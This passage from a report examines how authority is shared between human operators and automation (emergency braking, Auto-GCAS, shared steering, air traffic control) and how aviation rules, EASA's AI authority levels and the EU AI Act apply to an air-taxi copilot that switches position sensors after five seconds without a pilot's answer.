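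A system that rescues people may also encourage them to take more risks. Inagaki reported in 2011 that Japanese regulators worried about this in cars, so manufacturers designed automatic emergency braking to reduce the damage from a collision rather than to avoid it. Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on such brakes, because a driver gains nothing from a few seconds of inattention and has no time to step in if the brakes fail. That argument is weaker for fighter pilots, who might gain an advantage in combat by flying lower. Auto-GCAS displays two arrows that move toward each other as a pull-up approaches. Test pilots said the arrows helped them anticipate the pull-up, but Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could also use them to fly closer to the ground.

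According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, Auto-GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database. A false position could mislead it, as it does an airliner's terrain warning. On the 737 MAX, software that could act alone on one false reading caused two crashes. Designers who let a machine act without consent must therefore be especially careful about how it chooses its sensors.

### Two drivers at one wheel

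Giving the machine formal authority may not be enough if a person is still holding the controls. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, tested this with 11 people in a driving simulator. The car moved at a constant 10 metres per second along a winding road with ten obstacles. Drivers could not see two of the obstacles, and the automation could not detect another two. Drivers knew this, but not which obstacles were affected.

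The researchers compared five driving modes. In manual mode the person steered alone, and in automatic mode the automation did. In "Autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In "Active Safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over. In "Haptic Shared Control", the driver and the automation both acted on the steering wheel all the time. The driver could feel the automation's steering through the wheel, and could grip harder to overrule it or relax to let it steer.

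When driving alone, the drivers and the automation each hit every obstacle they couldn't detect and no others. The table shows how many obstacles they hit in the three shared modes.

| Mode | Both could detect the obstacle | Only the automation could | Only the driver could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 (29%) | 0 of 66 |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 (6%) | 1 of 66 (2%) |
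| Haptic Shared Control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 (5%) | 2 of 66 (3%) |

Sharing control prevented most of the collisions that the driver or the automation would have had alone. But when only the automation could detect an obstacle, Active Safety failed much more often than the other two shared modes. Drivers often would not let go of the steering wheel when the automation tried to steer around something they couldn't see. Inagaki's formulas leave this out because in them the machine's action always takes effect. A car whose automation could turn the road wheels without turning the steering wheel might have done better.

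Sharing also caused some collisions with obstacles that both could detect, which never happened when either drove alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare this to a passenger whose advice distracts the driver.

The researchers conclude that Haptic Shared Control worked best overall, but the evidence from collisions is weak. The shared modes differed significantly only for obstacles that the driver couldn't see, and for those, Haptic Shared Control and Autopilot did about equally well. The stronger evidence is that drivers using Haptic Shared Control strayed less from the centre line as they passed obstacles. This mode is also hard to apply to a system that uses one sensor at a time, because there is no halfway position between the GPS and the laser scanner.

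Faults were far more common in the experiment than on real roads, and no alarm signalled them. The design also guaranteed that the driver and the automation never missed the same obstacle. If both had missed an obstacle, no way of sharing control would have helped.

### Why stepping in is difficult

Management by exception lets the machine act quickly while the operator can still stop it, but the operator has to recognise in time that something is wrong. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), studied this problem in a proposed system of air traffic control. Aircraft would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart, and controllers would step in only when necessary.

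The researchers gave four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher the rules of the future system and asked them to solve a problem together. In a busy area where two streams of traffic crossed, one aircraft lost its radio just after reporting that it had begun to climb. Its altitude reports had failed too, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go.

One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would space the aircraft further apart than necessary. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controllers with messages. Taking charge of only the nearest aircraft would have left controlled and uncontrolled traffic mixed together. A general warning would have helped little unless the controllers knew what the silent aircraft would do. The group decided to leave the pilots to deal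 with the situation.

Dekker and Woods conclude that controllers under such a system would be in a double bind. If they step in early, they have too little evidence to justify it and may have to take charge of many aircraft, but if they wait for better evidence, the situation may get worse and leave them too little time to help. They may not learn the right moment from experience either, because after an early intervention nobody can tell whether it was needed.

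The study was exploratory and involved one small group looking at still pictures of a radar display. It can't show how often controllers would step in too late, but the group struggled even with no time limit.

An air-taxi pilot with a few seconds to veto a sensor switch would face a smaller version of the same problem. A pilot who vetoed quickly might block a necessary switch, and one who first looked for a landmark might run out of time to object. In the cost model, *h* could therefore be lower for a pilot with a short veto period than for one whose answer the system waits for.

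Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm triggered when a measurement crosses a threshold doesn't remove the dilemma, because designers typically set it to sound too early or too late. They recommend that the machine report its growing difficulty before it reaches its limit. The air-taxi software could show the gap between the GPS and the other two sensors widening from 5 metres to 10, so that the pilot could look for a landmark before the gap reached the 15-metre threshold. Dekker and Woods did not test this idea, and a display that reported every small drift could also cause false alerts.

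## What do the rules require?

Only one provision that bears on a disputed sensor, the rule on autopilots in large aeroplanes, mentions switching a sensor. The others deal with alerts, drivers or human oversight in general, so designers and regulators have to work out how they apply to sensors.

### Alerts in the cockpit

The US rule on flight-crew alerts, section 25.1322 of the standards for large aeroplanes, sorts alerts by how quickly the crew must act. Warnings and cautions both require immediate awareness, but a warning requires an immediate response and a caution a later one (US Department of Transportation, 2013). Both must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing (FAA, 2022). Pilots must be able to acknowledge and silence each alert, unless it has to be continuous.

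The rule also requires designers to prevent any alert that is "inappropriate or unnecessary". If the alerting system fails and the resulting alert makes it harder to fly safely, the crew must have a way to suppress the part meant to get their attention, such as a sound or a vibration. A control column that keeps shaking because of a false stall warning, as on the 737 MAX, is an example of such an alert.

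The rule sets no maximum rate of false alerts. When faults are rare, even a very accurate detector can give mostly false alerts. The rule's wording supports both a designer who argues that the sensors allow nothing better and a regulator who replies that most of the alerts are unnecessary.

Europe's version is the same in substance, and EASA's *CRD to NPA 2009-12* (2011) describes it as fully harmonised with the US proposal. Certification authorities have since adopted a policy, published by EASA, that any visual sign of an abnormal condition on a pilot's primary flight display counts as part of the alerting system. A "GPS unreliable" flag there would therefore have to meet the alerting rule. The policy does not mention marks on a separate map.

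### Overriding an autopilot

The US rule on autopilots, section 25.1329, took its present form in 2006. According to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006), the revision added provisions on overriding the autopilot and brought the rule closer to its European counterpart, which has an equivalent override provision.

eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* gives the text as of June 2026. Each pilot must have a quick-disconnect control on the control wheel. The autopilot also may not create a potential hazard when the crew apply force against it. At Nagoya, the autopilot met the first officer's push by moving the stabiliser the other way, which is the kind of hazard this provision addresses. For large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 29.1329* (2024) requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot.

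These provisions give the pilot control of the steering but not of the sensors. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot because its position estimate looks wrong will still see a map drawn from that same estimate.

Under the autopilot rule, switching sensors must cause no more than a "minor transient", a disturbance that does not significantly reduce safety margins and that the crew can handle easily. If an autopilot is following the middle of a street and a new sensor moves the calculated position by 60 metres, the autopilot would steer 60 metres to one side, perhaps towards a building. Designers could soften the change by phasing in the new position, but the aircraft would then keep partly using the old, false position for longer.

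The same rule forbids an autopilot to create hazardous deviations from the flight path, even when it malfunctions, assuming the pilot begins to correct them "within a reasonable period of time". The rule does not specify that time in seconds. The Lion Air captain took longer to use the trim switches than Boeing had assumed in its analysis of the 737 MAX. Neogi and colleagues report that after the MAX accidents, authorities asked two industry standards committees to deal with such assumptions. As of 2025, the industry still had no well-established guide to checking them.

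Another US rule, section 25.1302, requires equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". Neogi and colleagues point out that such requirements treat the aircraft as a tool of the pilot, who is responsible for its safety. They warn that a machine may have the authority to act while a person is responsible for the result. That person must then monitor the machine, which adds to their work.

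These sections cover large aeroplanes, so they would not automatically apply to an air taxi. Manufacturers and the regulator negotiate which rules a new type must meet. The rules for other kinds of aircraft include counterparts to section 25.1302, but Neogi and colleagues say the industry standards behind them may need adapting for air taxis.

### How EASA classifies AI by authority

In March 2024, EASA published Concept Paper Issue 2, the second version of its guidance on machine learning. The paper defines authority as "the ability to make decisions without the need for approval" from the other member of the team, and grades systems by how much authority the user keeps.

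| Level | What the AI-based system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions, and may make them, while the user can check each one and stop any action | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions fairly independently, while the user can still intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the user stepping in after an alert if safety requires it | Limited |
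| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

This classification does not change during a flight, unlike the ten-level scale of automation. A system's level reflects the most it can do, even if it rarely does it. An applicant who is unsure should assume the higher level. The level helps determine which of EASA's safety objectives the applicant must meet.

Level 2A includes systems that carry out decisions the user has made, so it covers a copilot that changes sensors only after the pilot agrees. One of EASA's notes makes this less clear by allowing some automatic action at Level 1, but the instruction to choose the higher level in doubtful cases would still put the copilot in 2A.

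EASA also limits how critical the software can be. Aviation software has assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. EASA wrote that it would initially accept supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, only in components below levels A and B. An air taxi relying on a false position could hit a tower, so software that chooses its position sensor might well need level A or B.

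The Concept Paper is not law. EASA began turning its work into rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. Its terms of reference for the project list rules on air taxis among those affected.

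On 3 June 2026, EASA also released a draft of Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, in which the user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules.

### Drivers and the Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles "at all times". Kelsch (2012), in *Arbitration between Driver and Automation*, explains that this led car designers to look for ways to let drivers override automation, and some people to reinterpret "control" as monitoring. But in simulator tests of automatic emergency steering that Kelsch describes, drivers' actions during the manoeuvre interfered with the automation, and the researchers had not yet found a good balance between letting drivers override it and letting it work.

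The convention relies heavily on the idea of a human driver. Vellinga, a legal scholar, counts more than 140 uses of the word "driver" in its 56 articles. Its member states have therefore amended it instead of dropping the requirement for a driver. An amendment in force since 2016 allows driver-assistance systems that meet international technical regulations or that the driver can override or switch off.

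Article 34 bis, in force since 2022, goes further. UNECE (2020), the UN commission responsible for the convention, proposed the text, under which a vehicle meets the requirement to have a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national law. The definitions, also published by the UK government (2021), make such a system responsible for monitoring the road and responding to events. That work presumably includes choosing between a camera and a radar, so the convention would not require a person to approve the choice.

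National and technical rules can still let a person override the system. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. According to the copy published by MarkLines, the system must manage all situations, including failures, but the driver can override it at any time.

The regulation also includes a time-out: if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, usually by slowing to a stop. The manoeuvre normally may not begin until at least ten seconds after the request. Stopping is fairly safe whichever sensor is right. An air taxi has no equally simple option, because even hovering in place between buildings depends on knowing its position.

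### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system in a safe state. All these duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

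The article does not generally require consent before a system acts, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the provision on automation bias requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible, not to prevent it. The bias arises during use, under working conditions that the provider may not control. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty would be hard to enforce, because proving that somebody relied too much on a machine often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Even awareness may not be enough, since explaining automation bias to Skitka's students reduced only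 one of the two kinds of error.

Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026, because an amending regulation had postponed it from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope (2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

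Aircraft are regulated separately, so neither date makes Article 14 binding on them. Under the amending regulation, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission makes aviation rules about AI safety components. Article 14 therefore applies to aircraft manufacturers only through those rules, and aviation authorities remain responsible for enforcing them. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards writing them.

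### A copilot that switches after five seconds

Suppose regulators apply the large-aeroplane rules to air taxis, and an air taxi's GPS drifts. The automated copilot alerts the pilot, gets no answer for five seconds, and switches to the laser scanner.

The designers would first have to categorize the alert. A five-second limit suggests a warning, because it leaves time only for an immediate response. If they called it a caution, a pilot could properly finish a radio call before dealing with it, but by then the system might already have treated the delay as permission to switch sensors. The designers could reply that the pilot doesn't need to respond, since the system switches sensors automatically. The alerting rule does not settle this disagreement.

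The switch would then have to cause no more than a minor transient. The designers could test this in a simulator, but they could not easily rely on the pilot to correct a bad switch "within a reasonable period of time", because the time-out exists for pilots who have not responded. It would be safest to show that even a wrong switch is harmless without the pilot's help, but that may be impossible in flight between buildings.

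The texts support an undo button more clearly. Article 14 refers to the power to reverse a system's output, and EASA's Level 2 requires that the user be able to intervene in every action. Without an undo button, the time-out version would be hard to classify as Level 2, and NPA 2025-07 does not cover Level 3.

Even with an undo button, the copilot's EASA level is uncertain. EASA's examples for Level 2A include an automatic landing decision that the pilot can overrule, and a reversible sensor switch looks similar. But the copilot also acts when the pilot is unconscious and nobody can overrule it. Since EASA classifies a system by the most it can do, a cautious applicant might have to consider Level 3.

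The copilot may also fall outside the classification. Issue 2 covers only systems that contain machine-learning models, and the original copilot runs on if-then rules. Issue 2 also does not yet address reinforcement learning, which the later copilot uses to decide when to give alerts. The draft of Issue 3 covers both techniques. But EASA excludes tasks that belong to parts of a system without AI, and a designer could argue that a five-second timer is one of those parts.

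None of these provisions determines whether silence may count as permission, or whether five seconds is long enough. In a paper for an aviation conference, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" To answer convincingly for this copilot, an applicant would need measurements of how long busy pilots take to read the alert, check the position and refuse the switch.
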